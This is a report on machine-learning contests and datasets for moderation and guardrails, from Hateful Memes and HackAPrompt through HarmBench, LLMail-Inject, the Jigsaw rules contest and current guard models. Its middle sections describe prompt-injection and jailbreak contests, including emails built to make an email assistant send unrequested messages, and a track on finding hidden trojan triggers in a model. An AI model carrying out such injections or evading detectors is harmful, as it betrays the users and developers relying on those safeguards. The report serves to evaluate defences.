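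The organisers limited submissions to guard against the kind of score fitting seen in text contests. Lippe and colleagues report a limit of one a day in the first phase and three in total in the final phase. But Zhong's trick works without feedback from a leaderboard, so these limits can't stop it. Withholding the test set wouldn't be enough either, because an entrant's code could still look for pairs when the platform ran it. One entrant on the forum suggested a test set without repeated pictures or captions and a rule that each prediction must be independent of the others.

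Facebook could have kept the confounders, which can stop a model from relying on one part of a meme, without letting the model use related memes in the test set. It could have drawn one meme at random from each trio for the test set and kept the other two out of the training data. Hateful memes and new-picture memes would still have had the same kind of captions, so a program that read only the captions would have gained little. But a test set of the same size would have needed three times as many trios, and each finished meme already took almost half an hour.

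### Research use and little trace in guardrails

The dataset became popular with researchers, according to *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (2022). That study had no labels for the test memes, so it tested its models on the 500 memes of the first development set. Such results are not comparable with the contest's final scores. The names of the sets can also be misleading. Velioglu and Rose found that 400 memes from the "seen" development set were also in the "unseen" one. A team that trained on the "seen" set and tested on the "unseen" one would mostly be testing its model on memes it had trained on.

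There is little evidence that deployed guardrails use the memes, even for the 2025 and 2026 guard models that check pictures as well as text. The toxicity checks in LLM Guard and Guardrails AI handle only text, and neither package offers a counterpart to Detoxify for memes. When Facebook AI announced the winners, it proposed the dataset as a test for future models and did not mention any plan to use a winning entry on Facebook. A recent model's test score would need careful interpretation because the memes have been public since 2020 and could be in its training data.

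The winning entries were much harder to reuse than Detoxify, even though Facebook required its prize winners to release their code and write a paper explaining how to reproduce their results. Someone rebuilding Zhu's entry would have to remove the caption from each picture, look up web topics, classify faces and run several large models.

The data is also a poor fit for a general guardrail. Facebook negotiated the picture licence for research, which may have discouraged companies from building products on it. The annotators had also removed slurs, nudity and calls to violence, so a model trained only on these memes would have few examples of many kinds of content that companies want to block.

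## Contests that collected attacks on chatbots

In the Jigsaw and Facebook contests, the organisers supplied labelled comments or memes and the entrants built classifiers. From 2023, several organisers instead gave entrants a chatbot that had instructions to follow, and entrants wrote messages meant to make it break them. A program checked whether each message had worked. These contests mainly produced datasets of messages rather than winning models.

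Most of the attacks these contests collected are prompt injections. The attacker puts instructions into text that an AI system will process, such as an email, so that the system follows them instead of the developer's instructions. Developers need examples to detect such attacks, and contests have become one of the main public sources.

### HackAPrompt and its target phrase

Learn Prompting, a group that teaches people to write prompts, ran HackAPrompt in 2023 with prizes worth $37,500. Its post *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* lists an open dataset of attacks as the first goal. AIcrowd's *HackAPrompt 2023 Challenge Rules* allowed unlimited submissions but counted only each entrant's best, and stated that the organisers planned to publish everything. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports 589,331 practice entries and 7,332 formal submissions. The prize money comes to about six cents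 per entry, whereas each of Facebook's memes had taken almost half an hour of paid work.

The levels became harder as the contest went on. In seven of the eight levels in the early test version that AIcrowd hosted, counting the practice one, entrants had to make the chatbot output a fixed phrase announcing that it had been hacked. In the other, they had to make it reveal a secret key. The organisers replaced the key with random characters when scoring entries, so an attack had to work for any key.

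A computer can check a chatbot's reply for a fixed phrase without human judgement. But entrants often put the phrase, or part of it, in their own messages, so a detector trained on those messages can score well by looking for it. Toxicity classifiers had similarly learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

The score for each level was

level × (10,000 − tokens used) × model multiplier.

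An entrant on the forum thread *Scoring function* noticed that the organisers had worked out their own example incorrectly. It concerned a 90-token attack on level 3 using ChatGPT, which had a multiplier of 2. The correct score is 59,460, and small changes to the attack have very different effects:

| Change to the example | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 59,460 |
| Half as many tokens | 59,730 |
| A model with a multiplier of 1 | 29,730 |
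| Level 4 instead of level 3 | 79,280 |

Shortening an attack gained an entrant almost nothing unless a rival had solved the same levels on the same model, in which case the shorter attack ranked higher. The leading entrants therefore had good reason to keep trimming messages that worked. This probably left many near-copies in the data and made the best entries shorter than real attacks, since a criminal gains little by saving a few words.

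In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection against such attacks, advises against using the dataset, objecting that its goal is too narrow and that it has no labels. Each entry does have a field recording whether it succeeded, but no label shows whether a failed entry was an attack or just somebody trying out the website.

HiddenLayer also gave samples from several datasets to three chatbots, which refused the HackAPrompt messages much less often than attacks from two better collections. The lower refusal rate is weak evidence that the messages are harmless, because a chatbot has little reason to refuse to output a silly phrase and, as HiddenLayer points out, the most dangerous attacks cause no refusal. Its warning about copies is more useful. Somebody has republished HackAPrompt as a "cleaned" dataset of 535,000 rows, so a developer who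 combines public datasets may include the same messages twice. The republished dataset also has many labelling errors at the hardest levels.

### Detectors trained on the entries

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) used HackAPrompt to train a prompt-injection detector. The 20,000 training examples also included harmless text and attacks built from templates. The test set came from other sources. The table compares the largest PromptShield model, which has eight billion parameters, with two earlier detectors, including Meta's PromptGuard.

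| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |

PromptGuard has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Jacob and colleagues care about low false positive rates because nearly all traffic is harmless.

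The comparison somewhat favours PromptShield. The researchers chose every detector's thresholds using the test set, and acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. All the test attacks came from templates, so the results don't show how well the detector handles attacks that people write. HackAPrompt's contribution is also unclear, because the researchers report the effect of removing chatbot conversations from the training data but not the effect of removing the contest entries.

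Another project, *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025), tried to remove the target-phrase shortcut by replacing the phrase's keyword in the HackAPrompt data with random strings of four to eight letters and digits. This prevents a classifier from memorising the word, but the classifier can still learn that an attack is a request to output some odd string, which is not what most real attackers want.

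### From the Trojan Detection Challenge to HarmBench

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, had two tracks, according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*. One was for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Entrants in this track had to build programs that automatically wrote attacks to get specified harmful behaviours out of a language model trained to avoid them. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists a $30,000 reward, and there were 128 participants in the large-model half of the red teaming track by CodaLab's count.

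Classifiers judged whether each attack had worked, which gave entrants a reason to fool the classifier rather than the model. *TDC 2023 Update* describes two safeguards against this. The organisers introduced new behaviours for the final phase, and they planned to check by hand 500 randomly chosen attacks from each of the top ten entries. A success rate of 80% measured on 500 attacks has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the check could expose an entry that mostly fooled the classifier but couldn't distinguish between entries with similar success rates.

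The organisers also measured how varied each entry's attacks were, presumably to discourage entrants from submitting many copies of one successful attack. Entrants could game this diversity score, so the rules banned raising it artificially. In the forum thread *Boosting the diversity metric*, an entrant asked what "artificial" meant and whether it covered running the same program from 50 different starting points.

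In the other track, entrants received a model containing thousands of hidden triggers, phrases that made it produce particular outputs. They knew the outputs and had to find the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), written by a participant, reports a run whose inputs scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the required outputs but only 0.167 for matching the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for random guesses. The program had found other inputs that produced the outputs, so success at producing them did not prove that an entrant had found the triggers. The organisers could see this only because they had planted the triggers themselves.

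The red teaming track led to HarmBench, a widely used test of how chatbots respond to harmful requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) list 510 behaviours in *HarmBench* and state that they modelled 200 of them on earlier datasets, including the challenge's. Mazeika had also organised the challenge. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a closer link, saying that HarmBench extends and re-releases the challenge's dataset. On either account, HarmBench drew on the organisers' list of behaviours, not the prompts that entrants wrote to elicit them.

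HarmBench also kept the practice of having a classifier judge success. For a behaviour y and attacks x₁ to x_N, the attack success rate is

(1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and c is 1 if the classifier finds the behaviour in it and 0 otherwise. Mazeika and colleagues worried that researchers would learn to game c. They tried out candidate classifiers on awkward cases, such as answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, and found that many of those used in earlier work were unreliable. They also fixed the length of the answers, because under older scoring methods the length alone could change the success rate by up to 30%.

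HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing. Its rules forbid tuning attacks or defences on the test behaviours or on others with the same meaning. Kaggle enforces a similar rule by hiding the test labels, but HarmBench is public, so its rule depends on researchers' cooperation.

### HarmBench in training and in testing

Some guard-model developers have used HarmBench for both training and testing. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), by Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, lists it among four datasets used "for testing and training". They trained their final classifier, which has 300 million parameters, on three other datasets and synthetic prompts instead. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.874 on HarmBench. A version from an earlier experiment on data cleaning scored 0.988, possibly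 because it had been trained on HarmBench prompts.

HarmBench causes another problem in this study because it contains only unsafe prompts. No false alarm is possible, so precision is always 100%. The area under the precision–recall curve is then 1 for any classifier, and the study duly reports 1 for all its own models. F1 depends only on recall, R:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R).

An F1 of 0.874 therefore means the classifier caught about 78% of the prompts. A program that flagged every prompt as unsafe would score perfectly on both measures.

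Other developers keep HarmBench out of training. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists 239 HarmBench prompts for testing and none for training, but its training data includes 520 harmful requests that, judging by the name and number, come from AdvBench. Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's standard behaviours partly on AdvBench, so some test prompts may closely resemble training ones.

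Holding out whole datasets for testing is stricter but leaves the same gap. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft trained models to predict whether a guardrail's decisions are correct. They tested on each of 13 datasets in turn, training on the other 12. When they tested on HarmBench, AdvBench was still in the training data. Researchers would have to compare the prompts themselves to rule out an overlap between the two.

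### LLMail-Inject and the value of being first

Microsoft and several partners ran a larger contest between December 2024 and April 2025. The contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), used a simulated assistant that reads a user's email and can send messages. Entrants wrote emails intended to make the assistant send a message the user had not asked for. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, get past any detectors, and cause the assistant to send a message with the right recipient and content. A computer recorded each step separately, so the data shows at which step an attempt failed.

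The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, an average of 550 each. The scoring was quite unlike HackAPrompt's. If k teams had solved a level earlier and n teams had solved it in all, a team received

max(0.75, 0.95ᵏ) × 0.85ⁿ

points for it. Length didn't matter. The first team to solve a level that three teams solved got 0.61 points, while the first to solve one that 23 teams solved got only 0.02. The formula rewarded speed and breaking strong defences. It also gave teams a reason to keep successful methods secret, because each new solver reduced everybody's points.

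Only 208,095 of the submissions were distinct. The organisers allowed people to resubmit the same email because one of the two target models behaved inconsistently, and teams also tried successful approaches on other levels. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe the emails as written by humans, but one leading team reported using a language model to generate variants.

For the second phase, the organisers blocked near-copies of successful emails. They had a language model paraphrase each sentence from those emails and measured how far each paraphrase was from the original. A new sentence counted as a copy if it was no farther from the original than the most distant paraphrase. This should have made the second set of attacks more varied, but the organisers also changed several other defences for that phase, so the effect of blocking copies is unknown. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend dividing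 the data by team and phase, because a random division would put variants of one attack in both the training and test sets.

### What a success label records

Jigsaw's labels record raters' opinions of a comment, whereas a success label records what one AI system did with a message. Nobody has to agree on a definition, and two people who check the log will get the same answer. But the label describes the defences as much as the message. The first phase of LLMail-Inject makes this clear:

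| | Emails that detectors missed | Emails that detectors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant sent a message | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Recipient was also correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 emails in the bottom left count as complete successes. The 21,400 next to them made the assistant do what the attacker wanted and failed only because a detector caught them. A developer who labeled all failed emails as harmless when training a new detector would train it to treat these attacks as safe.

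Luck also affects the labels when a model's answers vary from run to run. An email that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. HackAPrompt's organisers evaluated each submission only once and used the most predictable settings available, though according to AIcrowd's rules the results might still vary.

Failed messages need another kind of label, so Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to label them. They checked 200 of its labels by hand and agreed with 198. In the second phase, 3,688 emails counted as attacks because they had made the assistant send something. The language model labeled another 15,873 as attacks, 13,796 as unclear and 2,500 as not attacks. Almost half of these emails were therefore not labeled as attacks, although some of them may have been attacks.

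*CourtGuard* (2025) tested a detector on a random sample of 5,000 raw submissions and treated them all as attacks, so a detector that correctly let a harmless test message through would have been marked wrong. Abdelnabi and colleagues offer a safer subset of about 29,000 emails that made the assistant act, whether or not a detector caught them.

For copyright, HarmBench uses a program to check directly whether the model has reproduced protected text. For most other behaviours, a classifier trained to approximate human judgements assigns the label, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026). People's opinions of what counts as harmful therefore still affect the score, even though no person reads the answers.

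A guardrail has to decide whether to block a message before anyone knows what it will do. In LLMail-Inject, many successful attacks looked like ordinary office email, which is full of legitimate requests. Two versions of a Microsoft classifier that used only the text caught 60% and 68% of the first-phase emails that had made the assistant act. A language model prompted to look for injections caught 99%, though it cost much more to run. Its prompt described the assistant's task, so it could assess whether a request was meant for the person reading the email or for the assistant.

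## The 2025 contest on community rules

Jigsaw's fifth Kaggle contest, Agile Community Rules Classification, ran from July to October 2025. For each Reddit comment in the test set, entrants had to estimate the probability that it broke a written rule supplied with it. The most successful detector in LLMail-Inject similarly evaluated each email against a description of the assistant's task.

### A rule instead of a definition

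*Classifying Community Rule Violations with Transformers*, by Patil (2025), an entrant, shows a few rows of the training data. One comment, "Try appealing", is labeled as breaking a rule against legal advice. The comment is polite and would be welcome in many places, so it is unlikely to have counted as toxic in any of the earlier Jigsaw contests. A program needs the rule to classify it correctly.

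Each row of the data contained a comment, a rule and the name of the subreddit (a Reddit community) where the comment appeared. Jigsaw also supplied example comments for the rule, two that broke it and two that followed it.

This design avoids one of the main criticisms of Perspective. As *Bye Bye Perspective API* points out, that service gave a text the same score everywhere, although communities differ in what they accept. Under the 2025 design, a forum for legal questions could leave out the rule against legal advice. People can still disagree, but about narrower questions, such as whether a link to a free video stream counts as advertising.

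The rules were hypothetical, according to TheJoAI's summary of the contest page. A label therefore records whether a comment breaks a rule that Jigsaw chose, not necessarily whether the subreddit's own moderators would have removed it.

One entrant's early attempt suggests how badly a classifier does without the text of the rule. The entrant's diary on the Taiwanese technology site iThome doesn't name the contest but uses its column names. The entrant averaged the word embeddings of each comment and trained a classifier on the averages. It was 73.6% accurate on comments held back from the training file but scored only 0.535 on the leaderboard, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The entrant blamed the type of classifier and the averaging, which loses word order. Another likely cause is that its input didn't include the rules. It could learn to recognize comments that broke the rules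 in the training file, but this is little help with a different rule.

### Prizes, entrants and data

Jigsaw offered $100,000 in prizes, with $35,000 for first place, $25,000 for second, $15,000 for third and $5,000 for each of the next five. The site clist.by lists an entry in 2,131st place, so at least that many teams took part.

The tracker lists the metric only as "custom", but it was almost certainly a form of ROC AUC. Patil used AUC to check a model during development. The 15th-placed team submitted averaged ranks instead of probabilities, which would have been a poor choice under a metric that depended on the size of the predictions.

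The amount of training data is less certain. Patil gives about 8,000 labelled rows, but an apparent copy of the training file, which Aliguinga01 uploaded to Hugging Face in a model repository named *rule_violation*, is only 1.97 megabytes. With 8,000 rows, each would have about 250 characters, or roughly 40 words, for a rule and five comments. Patil describes most rules as 10 to 15 words long and many comments as 10 to 50, so a figure closer to 2,000 rows is more plausible. Both figures are far below the 1.8 million training comments of 2019.

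### Training on the examples in the test file

Entrants could train on more than the small training file, because the test file also contained labelled examples. When Kaggle ran an entrant's code on the hidden test file, the code could collect the example comments from every row, remove duplicates and train a model on them before scoring the comments whose labels Jigsaw had withheld.

This is test-time training, which updates a model on material supplied with the test set just before it makes predictions. It had already succeeded in the ARC Prize, where each puzzle comes with a few solved examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2024 contest used it and that the top three entries in 2025 combined it with ensembles.

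The best account of how it worked in the Jigsaw contest comes from the 15th-placed team. In the slides *Jigsaw 15th Solution*, Konishi (2025) lists seven models that the team combined. The scores are from the private leaderboard, and the times are for one run on Kaggle's machines.

| Model | Learned from | Score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Test examples and training file | 0.914 | 278 |
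| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Test examples | 0.906 | 90 |
| DeBERTa | Synthetic comments, then test examples | 0.901 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Test examples, training file and synthetic comments | 0.899 | 193 |
| BGE | Test examples | 0.895 | 56 |
| ModernBERT | Test examples | 0.889 | 30 |
| E5 | No training, retrieval only | 0.877 | 15 |
| All seven combined | – | 0.927 | 700 |

Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma are general language models. To get a score from such a model, a program can ask whether the comment breaks the rule and compare how strongly the model favours "yes" and "no" as its next word. If the model's raw scores for the two words are *a* and *b*, the probability of "yes" is

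eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

A Google tutorial on safety classifiers, *使用 Gemma 展示靈活的安全分類器* ("Demonstrating agile safety classifiers with Gemma"), uses the same calculation in a program named AgileClassifier. The contest's "agile" seems to come from Google's use of the word for a classifier that a developer can build quickly from a language model, without first collecting a huge dataset.

The E5 model instead turned comments into embeddings, and the program looked up the labelled examples most similar to each test comment. A comment close to known advertisements would get a high score under a rule against advertising. If the metric was ordinary AUC, this lookup put about 12% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 9% for the trained Qwen3 model and 7% for the ensemble.

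Most of the models' performance seems to have come from the supplied examples. The team had three large language models write 19,000 extra comments for DeBERTa to learn from before the run, but this raised its score only from 0.898 to 0.901. Training Qwen3 to predict whether a comment followed the rule, instead of whether it broke it, added 0.002. The same change didn't help Qwen2.5 or Gemma, and Konishi suspects the gain was luck.

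Even a gain that small could affect the final ranking. According to clist.by, the 97th-placed entry scored 0.92, less than 0.012 behind the 15th. The differences were much larger further down. About five weeks before the close, clist.by's list of Brazilian entrants showed the team in 797th place with 0.81 and the team in 967th with 0.62. The list doesn't record methods, but a gap like this would appear if some teams were using the examples in the test file and others had not yet thought of it.

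Kaggle provided two graphics processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each, modest hardware for training language models. According to Konishi, the teams that used Unsloth, a software library that makes this training faster and reduces the memory it needs, included those in first, second, seventh, eighth, ninth and 18th place. The sixth-placed team saved memory by replacing the part of its model that chooses among about 150,000 possible next words with one that chooses between two answers.

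### Gaming or a fair rehearsal

Other organisers would have disqualified these entries. In the forum thread *Are self-supervised or pseudo-label on test data allowed*, hengcherkeng asked DrivenData, the host of the Hateful Memes Challenge, about learning from test data. The organisers replied that they prohibited any training on the test set, even without labels. Their rules also required programs to process each test item without using information from the others.

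That rule makes sense when the test set contains only items to be judged. But in the Jigsaw contest, the organisers had put labelled examples in the test file for programs to use. The labels were real, unlike those in pseudo-labelling, and nobody had to extract hidden labels from the leaderboard. Konishi's slides from a month after the contest closed still show first and second place going to teams that trained on these examples.

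The method also resembles how a moderator might enforce a new rule, by writing it down, picking a few past comments that break it and a few that don't, and having software learn from them. On this view, training during the run was part of the task.

The resemblance is weaker for a rule that really is new. A moderator might supply four examples, the number in each row of the test file, but entrants pooled the examples from all the rows. If 1,000 test comments shared a rule, a program could have up to 4,000 examples of it before duplicates were removed. A community could collect that many only after enforcing the rule for some time. The contest scores are therefore a better guide for an established community than for a moderator on the first day of a rule.

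A fairer test of that first day would let a program use only the four examples in a comment's own row, but Konishi reports no such score. The retrieval result suggests that many test comments were very similar to examples with the same label, since a program that learned nothing still reached 0.877. Such similarity could also help in real moderation, because spammers repeat themselves, but not with the first advertisement of an unfamiliar kind.

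The method was not cheating, and the scores probably measure a useful skill, but they depend on examples that many moderators wouldn't have.

### Running time and missing thresholds

The ensemble took 700 of the 720 minutes Kaggle allowed. The six models other than Qwen3 used more than half of that time and together raised the score by only 0.013. Gemma scored within 0.008 of Qwen3 in about a third of the time, and Konishi singles it out for scoring well relative to its running time.

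These times cover the whole job, including training the model and scoring the test comments. A website could train the model once and then use it repeatedly, but the model wouldn't reflect a changed rule or corrected example until the website trained it again. A single community would have fewer examples than the contest, so training would take less time, but somebody would still have to run it and check the result. With retrieval, a moderator can add an example and the program can use it for the next comment.

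The way the team combined its models causes another problem in live use. The seven models spread their probabilities very differently, so the team converted each model's predictions to ranks and took a weighted average of the ranks, giving the two Qwen models a combined 45% of the weight. Ranking works well in a contest, where all the comments arrive at once and only their order matters.

A comment that arrives alone cannot be ranked, and in a batch its rank depends on the other comments. The same mildly promotional post might rank near the top when there is little spam and near the middle when there is a lot. A developer could solve this by comparing each new comment with a fixed collection of past ones, but would still have to choose a threshold, probably a different one for each rule, because the contest did not require any.

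Assume that the metric was ordinary AUC and that the scores of acceptable and rule-breaking comments followed two bell curves of equal width. At the winning methods' AUC of 0.927, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable comments would then catch roughly 39% of rule-breaking ones. Allowing 5% false alarms would raise this to about 66%. On a forum where 2% of 10,000 comments broke a rule, the stricter threshold would flag about 78 rule-breaking comments and 98 acceptable ones. A moderator could review this list quickly, but software that deleted everything on it would remove more acceptable comments than rule-breaking ones.

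### Rules came before the contest

Researchers had been giving models community rules as input for years. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) describes a model that takes as input a comment, a rule in the community's own words and, optionally, the earlier conversation. The training data paired comments that Reddit moderators had removed with the rule each one broke, as positive examples, and with another of the community's rules, as negative examples. This taught the model to tell rules apart. The researchers expected it to handle rules that were not in its training data, which Jigsaw later asked of entrants too.

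Other work used fixed categories. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) trained a simple classifier to sort removed comments from a Reddit forum about stocks into three kinds of violation. The classifier's AUC was 0.918, about the same as that of the best single model in Konishi's table. But the study used only 111 comments, selected because annotators largely agreed about them, and the classifier chose among three known rules instead of applying a new one.

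Companies that build guard models had also moved to written policies by then. Developers using Meta's Llama Guard list harm categories in the prompt and can replace them without retraining the model. Google's ShieldGemma answers yes or no to whether a text violates a policy in its prompt, much as the language models in the contest did for a rule. Its smallest version is built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which Konishi found performed well for its size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer-written policy and reasons about it before classifying a text.

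| Date | System or contest | What the model reads with the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* | A community's rule |
| December 2023 | Llama Guard | A list of harm categories |
| July 2024 | ShieldGemma | A harm policy |
| July 2025 | Jigsaw contest opens | A rule and labelled examples |
| 29 October 2025 | gpt-oss-safeguard | The developer's own policy |

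Llama Guard and ShieldGemma came out well before the contest opened, so neither could have taken the idea from it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard six days after the contest closed, too soon for the results to have shaped it. OpenAI's earlier work did play a small part in the contest, since Konishi's team wrote some of its synthetic comments with gpt-oss-120b, the general model from which OpenAI made the larger safeguard model.

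An earlier dataset had already combined guard-model prompts with community rules before Jigsaw did. Hugging Face has hosted it since at least March 2025, and it covers 221 online communities with between two and 17 rules each. Its prompt closely resembles Llama Guard's, and the model must decide whether a message is "unsafe" under the listed policy. Because the rules include posting only news from the past 30 days as well as being civil, "unsafe" in this dataset means that a message breaks a rule, even if it isn't dangerous.

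These guard models differ from the leading contest entries mainly in how they adapt to a new rule. A developer can change a sentence in a guard model's policy, and the next check will use it without any training. But the wording may leave cases open. A ban on legal advice doesn't settle whether "Try appealing" is advice or sympathy, whereas a few labelled comments can show how moderators apply the rule. Developers can combine the two approaches by putting examples in the prompt, as Konishi's team did with Qwen3, which it also trained.

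Konishi's figures do not measure how much training improved results over reading the rule alone. The only untrained model in the table is a retrieval model, not a language model that answers questions about a policy. A developer choosing between the two approaches would want a guard model and a newly trained classifier tested on the same comments, with the same number of examples.

### Use since the contest

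The contest produced a reusable method more than a reusable model. Unitary could publish Detoxify as a set of finished classifiers because each of the first three contests used a fixed set of labels for all comments. Entries in the 2025 contest were trained on the rules in the test file, so a developer with different rules would have to supply new examples and repeat the training.

There are few public signs that work from the contest was reused. The *rule_violation* repository holds a model and a copy of the training file, but the repository is probably an entrant's own work. A team from the payments company Mastercard finished 32nd, and Mastercard's *External events* lists the result without mentioning any product. LLM Guard's last release came out two months before the contest opened, so it could not have included anything from the contest. The language model in Guardrails AI's 2026 toxicity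 validator could judge text against any written rule, but the company kept the seven categories from 2019.

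## What current guard models keep from the contests

Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and NVIDIA publish guard models, which many developers now use in place of small classifiers such as Detoxify. The reports on Google's, IBM's and Alibaba's models list no Jigsaw data among their training sources. The models resemble contest entries mostly in how developers label examples and test the results, and it is hard to prove that these practices are linked to the contests.

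### Training data, categories and outputs

Google's training data is the easiest to trace. According to *ShieldGemma* (2024), the team had language models write 120,000 examples and added 14,000 from HH-RLHF, a public collection of chatbot conversations from Anthropic. Software then picked 15,000 of these for labelling, favouring examples that were hard for an existing model to classify, and 10,500 of them became training data. Jigsaw belongs to Google, but the team mentions Perspective only as earlier work and argues that human comments on the web differ significantly from prompts and chatbot answers. Three raters judged each example, and the majority decided the label. Jigsaw's first contest also used majority labels, but the method is too common to show that the team took it from there.

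IBM also started from HH-RLHF. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) describe pairing 7,000 of its prompts with answers from three language models and having three people label each pair. They later added synthetic data and 1,000 examples that an early version of the model was unsure about. They published the backgrounds of their 18 annotators, all in the United States. They also cite two works that classify attack techniques, one of them the paper by HackAPrompt's organisers. HackAPrompt may therefore have influenced how they sorted attacks, but their starting examples of attacks came from the other work, and there is no sign that they used the competition's entries.

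Alibaba's Qwen team discloses less. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic, but names no public dataset as a source. Several Qwen models voted on the labels for much of the data, and those labels had an F1 score above 0.9 on a human-labelled sample.

Some details about Llama Guard 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 come from evaluations by other groups. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compare 35 guard models in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, including their own small model for Russian and English. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes another model, which gives reasons for its verdicts. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from these accounts.

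| Guard model | Training data | Categories | Output | Test metrics | Link to the contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 14, based on Meta's usage policy | Safe or unsafe, with categories | – | Resemblance; direct reuse unknown |
| ShieldGemma | Synthetic text, HH-RLHF | 6 | Probability of "Yes" for each category | F1, area under the precision–recall curve | Resemblance |
| Granite Guardian | HH-RLHF, synthetic text, public question-answering data | 10, plus any the developer defines | "Yes" or "No", with a confidence score | AUC, F1 | Resemblance; possibly a copied convention for sorting attacks |
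| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million examples, sources undisclosed | 9 | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category | F1 | Resemblance; direct reuse unknown |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Partly derived from Aegis 2.0 | – | – | – | Direct reuse unknown |
| YuFeng-XGuard | S-Eval, BeaverTails and many other public datasets | – | Risk label with reasons | – | Direct reuse unknown |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 464,092 examples, corpus withheld | 14 main ones, used to balance the data and break down results | Safe or unsafe | F1, recall, error rates | Resemblance; direct reuse unknown |

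The Qwen team tested its guard model on HarmBench, which drew partly on the harmful behaviours listed for the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. This is the strongest link between any of these models and a contest.

The categories in current guard models suggest that their developers did not copy from Jigsaw. ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard have no label like "severe toxic", and none of their definitions mentions driving people out of a discussion. Qwen3Guard puts hate speech, insults, threats, harassment and offensive language into a single category called "Unethical Acts". Nearly everything the 2018 contest divided among six labels would belong there. The other eight categories cover subjects such as weapons, personal data and copyright.

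Direct reuse of contest data is hardest to rule out in models trained on many datasets. Huang and colleagues combined more than 55 public datasets to train their guard model. They list 10,000 texts from a collection called toxi-text-3M but don't say where those texts came from. Oblakov and colleagues count 19,551 source tags in their training data, which they have not released. A corpus like that could contain contest comments that even its developers haven't noticed.

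Other similarities probably arose because developers faced the same problems as contest organisers. To stop Qwen3Guard from treating the word "make" as dangerous, its developers paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". Oblakov and colleagues pair prompts about fascism with prompts about its history. Facebook used the same principle for the benign confounders in its Hateful Memes Challenge. ShieldGemma's team looked for identity terms in its training examples, had a language model swap them for others of the same type, and kept the original labels. Jigsaw's researchers had tried to reduce the same kind of bias by adding harmless passages that contained identity words, but the ShieldGemma team cites research on counterfactual fairness for its method, so it probably didn't take the idea from Jigsaw.

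The Qwen3Guard report defines its "controversial" label as covering text whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to dispute. To find such text, the Qwen team split its data in half. On each half it trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, then had both models label the other half. Text on which the two models disagreed was labeled "controversial". The label therefore marks text near a model's boundary between safe and unsafe, which may not be the text people disagree about, so it may not address the complaint that majority votes hide disagreement. Jigsaw's 2019 data, by contrast, recorded how many raters had objected to each comment.

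### An audit of filters and guard models

A guard model might have absorbed Jigsaw's idea of toxicity through undocumented data. One way to look for this is to give the same text to guard models and to a classifier trained on Jigsaw's labels. Stranisci and colleagues did this in June 2026, using sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The four filters tested were Dolma's fastText classifier, trained on comments from the 2018 contest; a list of slurs; a list of sexual words known as the Shutterstock list; and HateBERT, a language model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The three guard models were Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, each with about eight billion parameters.

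The sentences came from 102,727 English documents. At least one filter had flagged 72,659 of the sentences, and another 257,210 came from the same documents but had triggered no filter. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

All three guard models agreed only weakly with Dolma's Jigsaw-trained filter. They agreed more with the list of sexual words, with a kappa of 0.25 for Llama Guard and 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. If the guard models had simply inherited the contest's idea of toxicity, the Jigsaw-trained filter should have been the closer match. A weaker influence is still possible, because kappa compares yes-or-no decisions and could change with the filter's threshold. The filter also largely ignores word order, so a better classifier trained on the same comments might agree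 more with the guard models.

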